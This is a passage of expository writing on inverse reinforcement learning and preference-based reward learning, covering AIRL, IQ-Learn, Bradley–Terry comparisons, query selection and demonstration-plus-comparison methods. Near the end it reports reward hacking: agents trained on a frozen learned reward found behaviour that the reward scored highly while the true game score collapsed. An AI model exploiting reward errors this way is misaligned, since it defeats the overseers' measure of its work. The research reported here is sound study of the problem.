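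The most elaborate change was adding an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the image from that list. Tucker and colleagues used one because the screen contains far more numbers than the task requires. In Pong, the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, together with the score, are enough. An autoencoder needs no demonstrations, so they trained it on frames from random play and gave the compressed images to the reward network. The policy still received the raw images, because it could practise more without needing more demonstrations.

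Standard autoencoders often lost the ball. A ball covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, so leaving it out barely raises the average error. But simple games use only a few colours, and Tucker and colleagues took advantage of this by having the network assign each pixel to a colour class instead of predicting its brightness directly. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the network outputs a vector of class scores $z_{ij}$, and the model is

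$$c_{ij} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(z_{ij}), \qquad x_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_{c_{ij}}, \sigma_{c_{ij}}^2\bigr).$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the pixel's class, which corresponds roughly to a type of object, and $x_{ij}$ is the pixel's brightness. Training adjusts the scores, means and spreads together to make the real frames as probable as possible. On Pong, this version drew the moving ball much more sharply than a conventional autoencoder did, although the two had about the same mean squared error.

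### Results on Catcher and Enduro

For each variant, Tucker and colleagues learned a reward and a policy together from the eight trajectories of a PPO-trained expert, then measured the policy's score under the true reward.

In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, earning 1 point for a catch and losing 1 for a miss. The best variants performed nearly as well as the expert. Using the larger dataset improved performance the most. The autoencoder did not help, perhaps because the game looks so simple. Giving the reward network the action as well as the state made little difference. All variants had high variance.

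Enduro is an Atari racing game with more complicated physics, and its cars and background change colour over time. The baseline scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger dataset, the policies scored some points, both with and without the autoencoder, but far fewer than the expert, who scored over 400. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. By then, Christiano and colleagues had matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of their Atari games using human comparisons.

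Tucker and colleagues also tested their explanation for the baseline's failure, that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations. They ran it on new trajectories from the same expert and counted how often it classified them as not the expert's. Ideally this rate would be 50%. A higher rate means the discriminator has memorised the eight recordings and rejects equally good play that differs from them.

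The larger dataset greatly reduced this rate in both games. On Enduro, the autoencoder reduced it even more. The discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 frames of compressed images than with more than 16,000 frames of raw images. Yet dataset size affected the policy's score more than the autoencoder did, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Tucker and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset may also help in other ways.

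One possible explanation is the way they gave the discriminator more data. To collect $k$ rollouts, they ran $k$ steps of policy training for each round of discriminator training. The policy therefore had more time to adapt to each version of the reward, which could have helped even without the extra data. They left varying the two separately to later work.

In Tucker and colleagues' comparisons, the autoencoder reduced overfitting but did not raise the score on Catcher, and most of the improvement came from the larger dataset. They nonetheless write in their discussion that the autoencoder substantially improved performance. They also describe reward normalisation as one of two key changes needed for stable training, but none of the published comparisons isolates its effect, so its contribution is unknown.

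### Why a good score does not validate the reward

The policy's score is indirect evidence about the reward, because in AIRL the policy trains on a long series of changing rewards. The final reward may not be enough to teach a new policy the game. Fu and colleagues had trained new policies on their finished rewards, and later researchers did the same in a small maze task called PointMaze. Tucker and colleagues reported only the scores of policies trained alongside the reward.

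Even a perfectly trained AIRL reward may describe the expert's habits instead of the goal, because $f$ converges to the expert's advantage function. In Catcher, that function would reward pressing "left" whenever the block is to the left of the paddle, and a policy trained on it would catch the blocks. If someone reversed the controls, a new policy trained on the same reward would still press "left" and move away from every block.

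A low score is ambiguous too. The Enduro policies may have hit other cars because the learned reward did not penalise collisions, or because PPO failed to optimise a reward that did penalise them.

### Learning from pixels since 2018

The gap that Tucker and colleagues pointed out between optimising known rewards and learning them has narrowed since 2018, as measured by policy scores. Some methods now match an expert on individual games from pixels and demonstrations alone. But these results cover only a handful of games, often with a trained program as the demonstrator, and they provide little evidence about whether the learned rewards are correct.

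Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, made progress by removing the contest between policy and discriminator. Their method trains a single network, $Q$, which determines both the policy and the reward. The policy is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and the reward comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s'\mid s,a)\, V_Q(s'),$$

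where $V_Q$ is the smoothed maximum of $Q$.

The version they used on Atari maximises, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \Bigl(R_Q(s_t,a_t) - \tfrac{1}{4\alpha}R_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\Bigr)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_Q(s_0)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the squared term discourages large rewards. Without that term, this is the maximum causal entropy likelihood. The advantage of searching over $Q$ instead of rewards is that $V_Q$ follows directly from the network's outputs.

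With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn reached expert level on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. GAIL stayed near random play even after a million steps. Garg and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true reward on Hopper, a simulated robot, and found a correlation of 0.99. Hopper has a compact state description, so this result does not show how accurate a reward learned from pixels would be. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

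In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) extended Bayesian IRL to raw pixels, which they believe nobody had done before. Their method, QVIRL, learns a probability distribution over optimal Q-values and converts it into a distribution over rewards, which saves computation in the same way as IQ-Learn. They tested it on two Atari games with 20 demonstrations from a trained program. The table gives the average scores, including AVRIL's, an earlier Bayesian method.

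| | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

Behavioural cloning infers no reward, yet it scores within a point of the best method on Pong. A high Pong score is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the right reward. Cloning does less well on Space Invaders, but still reaches about 80 percent of IQ-Learn's score.

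Bajgar and colleagues checked the rewards directly in small grid environments, where the true reward is known. QVIRL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in 90 percent of the states, compared with 52 percent for AVRIL. For the Atari games, they instead report scores and how well each method predicts the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations. QVIRL predicted these actions best, but a reward that only describes the expert's habits can also predict them accurately.

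Some policies have far outscored their demonstrators for reasons that have little to do with inferring a goal. Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, reported scores up to five times the demonstrator's on Atari. Their method, GIRIL, trains a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state, and rewards the policy for reaching states the model predicts badly. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combined this curiosity reward with a bonus for visiting varied states and a discriminator's imitation reward. They used a tenth of the expert's play up to its first lost life, or about 12 to 200 steps, and their policies averaged 5.33 times the expert's score over six games.

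When Zhao and colleagues removed the imitation reward, the average was still 4.71. With the imitation reward alone, it was 0.37. Their discriminator used the variational bottleneck that Tucker and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for overfitting, but it had far less data than the eight trajectories Tucker and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend partly on the games rewarding novelty. In many games, a player who keeps reaching new screens also earns points, so a reward for novelty would do well there whatever the demonstrator wanted. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) instead used rankings of the demonstrations to try to outperform them.

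A reward network that learns from the screen can also simply read the score, which is often displayed there. Such a network could train a good policy without learning what earns points, but it would be useless for a task with no score on display. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) reports that reward models for Atari often focus mainly on the score pixels, and its experiments mask them. Tucker and colleagues do not mention masking.

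Adversarial methods like AIRL are still hard to train. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search for better ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. The formula it found outperformed those of AIRL and GAIL on simulated robots and simplified Atari games. The search aimed for stable imitation, not recovery of the expert's true reward. The researchers fixed the length of each episode for the robots but let it vary for the games, because fixing it there made performance much worse. The game scores may therefore depend partly on information revealed by an episode's ending.

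*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent result from camera images. A robot arm was given recordings of a task performed under human control, without rewards or the operator's actions. In under 40 minutes of training, it learned to pick up and place an object with 82 percent success, compared with 12 percent for behavioural cloning, which did have the actions. The 82 percent is for the best saved version of each run, chosen afterwards, while the final versions averaged 68 percent.

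Han and colleagues train the reward on all of the robot's past experience, a larger version of the 2018 dataset expansion. Training the reward, value estimates and policy only on recent experience made learning slower and less stable. They also learn a model of how the robot's actions change what it sees, and use it to plan. Their AIRL baseline, which used neither planning nor past data, had negligible success even in simulation, so they did not try it on the real robots.

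## Inferring a reward from pairwise comparisons

Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which came closer. Comparisons therefore allow reward learning for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, so an algorithm needs many answers or well-chosen questions.

### The Bradley–Terry model

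Most methods apply the Boltzmann-rational formula to a choice between two fragments, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. With $\beta = 1$, and writing $\succ$ for "preferred to", the formula becomes

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{\exp\sum_{\xi_1} R(s,a)}{\exp\sum_{\xi_1} R(s,a) + \exp\sum_{\xi_2} R(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the total reward of $\xi_1$ minus that of $\xi_2$. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how likely each is to win. The sums usually leave out the discount, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when something happens within a short fragment.

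In the three-room example, the intended reward gives B one point more than C, so it predicts that a person will choose B over C with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$. The rival reward, which swaps the values of B and C, predicts 0.269.

To fit a reward, we minimise the *cross-entropy loss*

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(\xi_1,\xi_2,\mu)} \Bigl[\mu \log P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) + (1-\mu)\log P(\xi_2 \succ \xi_1)\Bigr],$$

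where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first fragment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. Without ties, this is the same as maximum likelihood. If someone chooses B over C 8 times out of 10, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.8, which requires a difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The intended difference is 1, and with only ten answers the standard error is about 0.8, so an error of this size is unsurprising.

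These ten answers still favour the intended reward over the rival by about 400 to 1. The ten demonstrated visits favoured it by only 2.7 to 1, because seven of them were to room A, which has the same value under both rewards. Comparisons can focus on the rooms where the two rewards differ, though these ten provide no information about room A.

### From whole fragments to single steps

People judge whole fragments, but the reward function has to score each step. Suppose each step has its own adjustable reward, and the current rewards give probability $p$ to the person's answer. One gradient update then raises the reward of every step in the chosen fragment by the same amount, proportional to $1-p$, and lowers the reward of every step in the other fragment by that amount. A single answer is therefore not enough to identify which step determined the person's choice.

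The credit becomes more specific because the same states and actions recur in other fragments, and the reward function must score them the same way each time. Suppose each fragment now visits two rooms, and a person prefers "A then C" to "B then C". Room C adds the same amount to both totals and cancels, so only the rewards of A and B change. Over many comparisons, steps that appear mostly in chosen fragments end up with high rewards. A neural network also gives similar rewards to states that look alike, which reduces the number of comparisons needed if those states are also alike in the ways the person cares about.

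*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) first uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a return for each trajectory, then divides that return equally among the trajectory's steps. A decision tree sorts the steps into groups using simple threshold rules, and each group's reward is the average share of its steps. For example, if a group contains eight steps from a trajectory worth 2 per step and two steps from one worth 0.5 per step, its reward is 1.7. A mistake in a good trajectory at first receives as much credit as the steps that made the trajectory good, and only averaging over other trajectories corrects this. In earlier work, dividing the return equally had proved more robust than several more sophisticated rules.

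### The 2017 training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the approach up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Their system repeats four steps, which run in parallel:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the system cuts its trajectories into fragments of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two fragments as video clips and chooses one, calls a tie or says that they can't compare them. The system discards answers of the last kind.
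3. Three reward networks train on the collected answers, each with its own random resample of the data. The system normalises their outputs and averages them to get the learned reward.
4. The policy trains on the learned reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and its new behaviour supplies new fragments.

Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry model. They assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$, because real people sometimes press the wrong key even when one fragment is much better. The original model gives such mistakes almost no probability, so a wrong answer about a pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss. In the changed model, it adds at most about 3. The change also affects the fit when the options are close. Eight choices out of ten now imply a difference of $\ln 5$ instead of $\ln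 4$, because random answers account for some of the choices of C.

They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because either could have revealed the task.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained with 1,400 answers that a program generated from the true reward did slightly better than those trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to train on because it also assigns positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

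The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human answers per game, the policies learned a good deal on most of the seven games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom earns points, but people also preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking.

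The labellers in these experiments had written instructions about what counts as good play, such as passing as many cars as possible, so they were applying a goal that the researchers could already state. On the simulated ant, human answers led to better performance than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. Each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robot tasks.

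The system also learned behaviours that had no ready-made reward. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. The researchers gave these answers themselves.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Comparing clips was also more informative per question than comparing single frames. On the robot tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

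The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. At those prices, they saw diminishing returns from reducing the number of answers further.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A household robot can't ask its owner thousands of questions, so robotics researchers have tried to learn more from each one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed *volume removal* in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate reward functions. Each answer reduces the weight of the candidates under which that answer was unlikely, and the algorithm picks the question that should remove the most weight on average. In simulated driving, this found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their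 questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this criterion. If $\bar p$ is the candidates' average probability that the person will choose the first option, the expected amount removed is

$$1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2.$$

This is largest at $\bar p = ½$. Two identical fragments always give $\bar p = ½$, so comparing them is an optimal question even though the answer gives no information. Volume removal had worked in practice because the optimiser usually settled on a different, locally optimal question. Even then, the options were often hard to tell apart. For example, a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second treated as equally likely, would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

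Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the *information gain*,

$$H(q) - \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[H(q \mid R)\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the algorithm knew the person's reward, and it is large when the person finds the options hard to separate. A good question is therefore one whose answer the algorithm can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

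Christiano and colleagues used *ensemble disagreement*. Their system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three reward networks' predictions varied most. The table applies all three criteria to the three rooms, giving equal weight to the only two candidates, the intended reward and the rival.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Variance of predictions |
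|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.053 |
| A or B? | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| A or A? | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only volume removal scores the meaningless question as highly as the useful one. Ensemble disagreement ranks the questions correctly here, but it depends on the networks being a fair sample of the plausible rewards, and three networks trained on overlapping data may all make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Bewley and colleagues compared each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones and found this satisfactory.

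The evidence for information gain is better, but it comes from small problems in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users in each of four environments, and learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four. The simulated users followed the choice model that the algorithm assumed, so the studies with people are a stronger test. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm, with 15 questions from each method. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

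Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. If each question has a penalty in the same units, the algorithm should stop once no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found faster learning with information gain. It combines these questions with demonstrations, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) did in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

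More information about the reward does not always lead to better decisions, because many different rewards have the same optimal policy. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, therefore estimate how much an answer would improve the robot's next action, and ask only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In simulated driving, their method asked fewer questions and scored higher than both a method that asked at random times and one that asked when uncertain. In the three-room example, a robot following this rule would never ask about B and C, because it should enter A under either candidate reward. That is efficient as long as A stays open, but if someone later locked A, the robot would not know whether to enter B or C.

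### When choices do not follow the model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a single reward, and that the rewards of two options determine the odds of choosing one over the other. Under the model these odds multiply, so if someone prefers A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or 94 percent of the time. If they actually choose A over C only 80 percent of the time, no reward function fits all three figures, but the algorithm will still return one.

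*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with enough data, the fit minimises the KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they prefer. If all three pairs appear equally often in the example, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are spaced 0.97 apart. If nobody compares A with C, they are spaced 1.39 apart, and the model wrongly predicts 94 percent for the missing pair.

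A synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows how easily this error can go unnoticed. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that the probabilities no longer followed the model but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was about as close to that best fit as it was with unaltered data. But its predicted choice probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data, and more comparisons would not remove this extra error.

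The misfit is worse when preferences form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who judges a robot by its position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Such a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling answers from several people can also produce a cycle, even if each person is consistent. No reward function can represent a cycle, and a fitted reward may rank any of the three options first, depending on which pair people aren't asked about. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by training a policy on the preferences without a reward function. People can also depart from the model by judging something other than total reward, or by answering carelessly.

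Pukdee and colleagues show that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model if the preferred and rejected items come independently from two separate sources. An item's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the "preferred" source produces it and how often the "rejected" source does. This condition can fail for language models, which developers often train on comparisons of answers to the same prompt. If someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Bradley–Terry may not fit.

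Even when the model holds, some sets of comparisons are more useful than others. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning is easier when the options differ clearly in reward and when the comparisons link them well, which they call *connectivity*. Comparing only A with B gives zero connectivity and leaves C's reward undetermined. Comparing A with B and B with C links all three rooms, and comparing all three pairs equally often doubles the connectivity.

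They also measured connectivity in four public datasets of language-model comparisons. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on the same questions. The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test questions and gave 74 and 75 percent accuracy. A third had the highest connectivity and gave 78 percent, although its reward differences were the smallest. The fourth gave 82 percent, but the test questions came from that dataset. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them.

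### Adding reasons to the answers

A reward can fit every comparison and still depend on the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward for redness fits all the answers. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, but a short reason such as "because the box is larger" would.

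ReCouPLe represents each trajectory, and each reason a person gives for a choice, as a vector. It splits the trajectory's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a part perpendicular to it, and splits the reward into two corresponding parts. Training requires the first part of the reward to predict the person's choice. The stricter of the method's two versions also pushes the second part to be equal for both trajectories, so that colour or background can't account for the choice.

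To test this, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and counted how often the learned reward still ranked the correct trajectory higher. The table gives the percentages for rewards learned from images. All rows except the first use data from all four tasks.

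| Training data and method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 17 | 61 | 46 | 5 |
| Comparisons only | 53 | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| Reasons as an extra prediction task | 81 | 97 | 95 | 83 |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

With the original colours, the reward in the first row was right at least 83 percent of the time. After the colours were swapped, it was right 5 percent of the time on Pull, which means it had learned colour almost exclusively. Pooling the tasks fixes part of the problem even without reasons, because red goes with the larger cube in some tasks and the smaller cube in others. The reasons account for the rest of the improvement.

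The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the robot received a compact description of the scene instead of images. With two tasks, ReCouPLe raised accuracy on Pick from 60 to 82 percent, but with four, it scored 86 percent on Pull, below the 91 percent from pooled comparisons alone. ReCouPLe still reached 78 percent on Pick when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

A program generated all the choices and reasons in these tests. In the cube tasks, the reason given was always that the cube was larger, and that reason was always correct. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, or leave out part of what influenced them. Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people or robots.

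## Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Suppose someone goes through the three-room example ten times and always enters room A. The intended reward (2, 1, 0) and the rival (2, 0, 1) both give each visit a probability of about 0.67, so the ten visits leave the odds between them unchanged. If the person also prefers B to C in three comparisons, each answer is 0.731/0.269 ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the intended reward as under the rival. The three answers multiply the odds in favor of the intended reward by about 20. If the two rewards were equally likely at the start, the intended reward now has a probability of about 0.95.

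The comparisons would not be enough without the demonstrations. A third candidate, (0, 2, 1), makes B the best room and A the worst. It puts B one point above C, so it predicts the three answers exactly as well as the intended reward. But it gives a visit to A a probability of only 0.09, so ten such visits nearly rule it out. The table shows each candidate's posterior probability, with equal priors and $\beta = 1$.

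| Data | Intended (2, 1, 0) | Rival (2, 0, 1) | Third candidate (0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations | 0.500 | 0.500 | <0.001 |
| Three comparisons | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.488 |
| Both | 0.953 | 0.047 | <0.001 |

Demonstrations and comparisons each resolve an ambiguity that the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues give a general condition under which two data sources complement each other in this way.

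### One likelihood for both kinds of data

To get the last row of the table, we multiply the two likelihoods. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of comparisons and $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, then

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta_D R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta_D R(\xi'))} \prod_{(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta_C (R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2))\bigr)}.$$

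The sum in the first denominator covers every trajectory the person could have produced. Multiplying the factors assumes that, for a given reward, the demonstrations and answers are all independent of one another. This assumption fails if the person chooses an answer just to be consistent with an earlier demonstration.

Demonstrations and answers have separate values of $\beta$ because a person may be clumsy at steering a robot but good at judging what it does. These values determine how much a demonstration counts relative to an answer. With $\beta_D = 1$, the ten visits to A favour the intended reward over the third candidate by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to 1. With $\beta_D = 0.02$, they favour it by only 1.5 to 1.

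Both factors come from the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to every kind of feedback under the name *reward-rational choice*. To add a new kind of feedback, we need to know which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping a *grounding function*. Demonstrations and comparisons hardly need one because their options are already trajectories.

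Other feedback is harder to interpret as a choice. Suppose a robot is heading for room C and someone switches it off. The person chose between letting it continue, which stands for a trajectory that ends in C, and switching it off, which stands for one in which it stays where it is. The choice is evidence that staying still earns more reward than entering C. Similarly, a push on a robot's arm is a choice among possible pushes, including none, and each push stands for a different change to the planned motion. Even a hand-written reward can be treated as a choice among the rewards the designer might have written, each standing for the behaviour it would produce in the designer's test environment.

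Once we specify the options and the grounding function, the new feedback adds one more factor to the likelihood. It also adds another $\beta$ and another guess about which options the person was choosing from, and either can be wrong.

The joint likelihood takes a lot of computation because of its first denominator, whereas the denominator for a comparison has only two terms. Several systems that mix the two kinds of data therefore avoid the full formula, and they use the demonstrations for different purposes.

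### Using demonstrations to guide the policy

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), extended the system that Christiano and colleagues had built a year earlier. They saw two problems with using comparisons alone. A policy that explores at random rarely does anything worth comparing, and a person answering questions supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Their training procedure works as follows:

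1. A policy learns to imitate human demonstrations.
2. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. A reward network trains on the answers with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned reward attached to each step.
5. The policy practises in the game while the annotator compares new clips and the reward network continues to train.

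The policy is a network that estimates Q-values. On the demonstrated steps, an extra loss pushes the Q-value of the human's action above those of all other actions by a fixed margin. The demonstrations stay in the policy's data until training ends.

In this basic version, the reward network never trains on the demonstrations. They affect the reward only indirectly, because a policy that plays somewhat like a person produces more informative clips. A second version adds *automatic labels*. The program pairs each clip from the first round of questions with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. The 500 questions in the first round each compare two clips, so this adds 1,000 labelled pairs without any work from the annotator.

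Ibarz and colleagues tested both versions on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. A program with access to the true score judged most of the comparisons. They also ran the system without demonstrations and, separately, trained a policy by imitation alone.

Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring. On Hero, extra comparisons did not help unless the system also had demonstrations. On Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave a better score than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. On most of the remaining games, the demonstrations made no clear difference.

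The system that combined demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation on at least seven of the nine games (the paper's counts vary), and about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this. It also outscored humans on Pong and Enduro, which Ibarz and colleagues note would be impossible even with perfect imitation.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst of the nine games had a higher normalised score than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The automatic labels helped most on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games that the team had chosen because they are hard to explore.

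These results show that demonstrations help a policy learn, but they are weaker evidence that demonstrations improve the learned reward. In the basic version, a policy could score better because it started from better play, even if the reward network was no more accurate.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Ibarz and colleagues also tested the learned rewards more directly. For each game, they took the reward network from the best run, stopped training it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the network had learned the game's goal, the new agent should have had an easier task than the original policy, which had to follow a reward that kept changing.

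The new agents did not do significantly better on any game, and on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those three games, the agents found behaviour that the network rewarded highly but that earned few points. As training continued, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

In the original runs, the annotator had prevented this. When a policy starts to exploit an error in the reward, the behaviour soon appears in the clips, the annotator marks it as worse, and training the network on that answer corrects the error. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward. The score sometimes dropped temporarily in the original runs too, especially when some answers were wrong. They conclude that keeping a person in the loop protects effectively against exploitation in Atari games.

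On Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the program's answers agreed reasonably well with the true score on the play of the policy trained alongside it, so checking the reward on that play would not have revealed the problem. The new agent reached situations that this policy did not visit, where the learned reward was wrong. A good correlation on one policy's behaviour therefore does not mean that the reward is safe to optimise with another.

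### Demonstrations first, then questions

Robotics researchers can't usually collect thousands of answers. DemPref, the method that Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019, stays closer to the joint likelihood. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, with a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. The demonstrations give a first distribution over the weights,

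$$b_0(w) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \exp\Bigl(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \Phi(\xi)\Bigr),$$

and each answer to a comparison then updates this distribution by Bayes' rule.

DemPref's formula omits the computationally demanding denominator of the joint likelihood, which can bias the inferred weights. Suppose every possible trajectory has the same amount of some feature. A demonstration then gives no information about that feature's weight, and the feature cancels out of the full likelihood. Without the denominator, the feature remains, so the demonstration counts as evidence for a high weight. Later comparisons can't correct this error because both options always have the same amount of the feature.

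In simulation, adding a single demonstration reduced the number of questions needed. Palan and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. With one demonstration and ten questions, DemPref did as well as questions alone did after about 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. The first two figures are probably extrapolations, since the paper describes runs of 25 questions.

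Palan and colleagues also used the demonstration in the questions themselves. In a variant called *iterated correction*, the person ranks the demonstration and two new trajectories. The favourite takes the demonstration's place in the next question, so every question includes at least one reasonable option. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, the ordinary method needed about 20 questions to match ten questions with iterated correction when the demonstration was good, and far more than 25 when it was poor.

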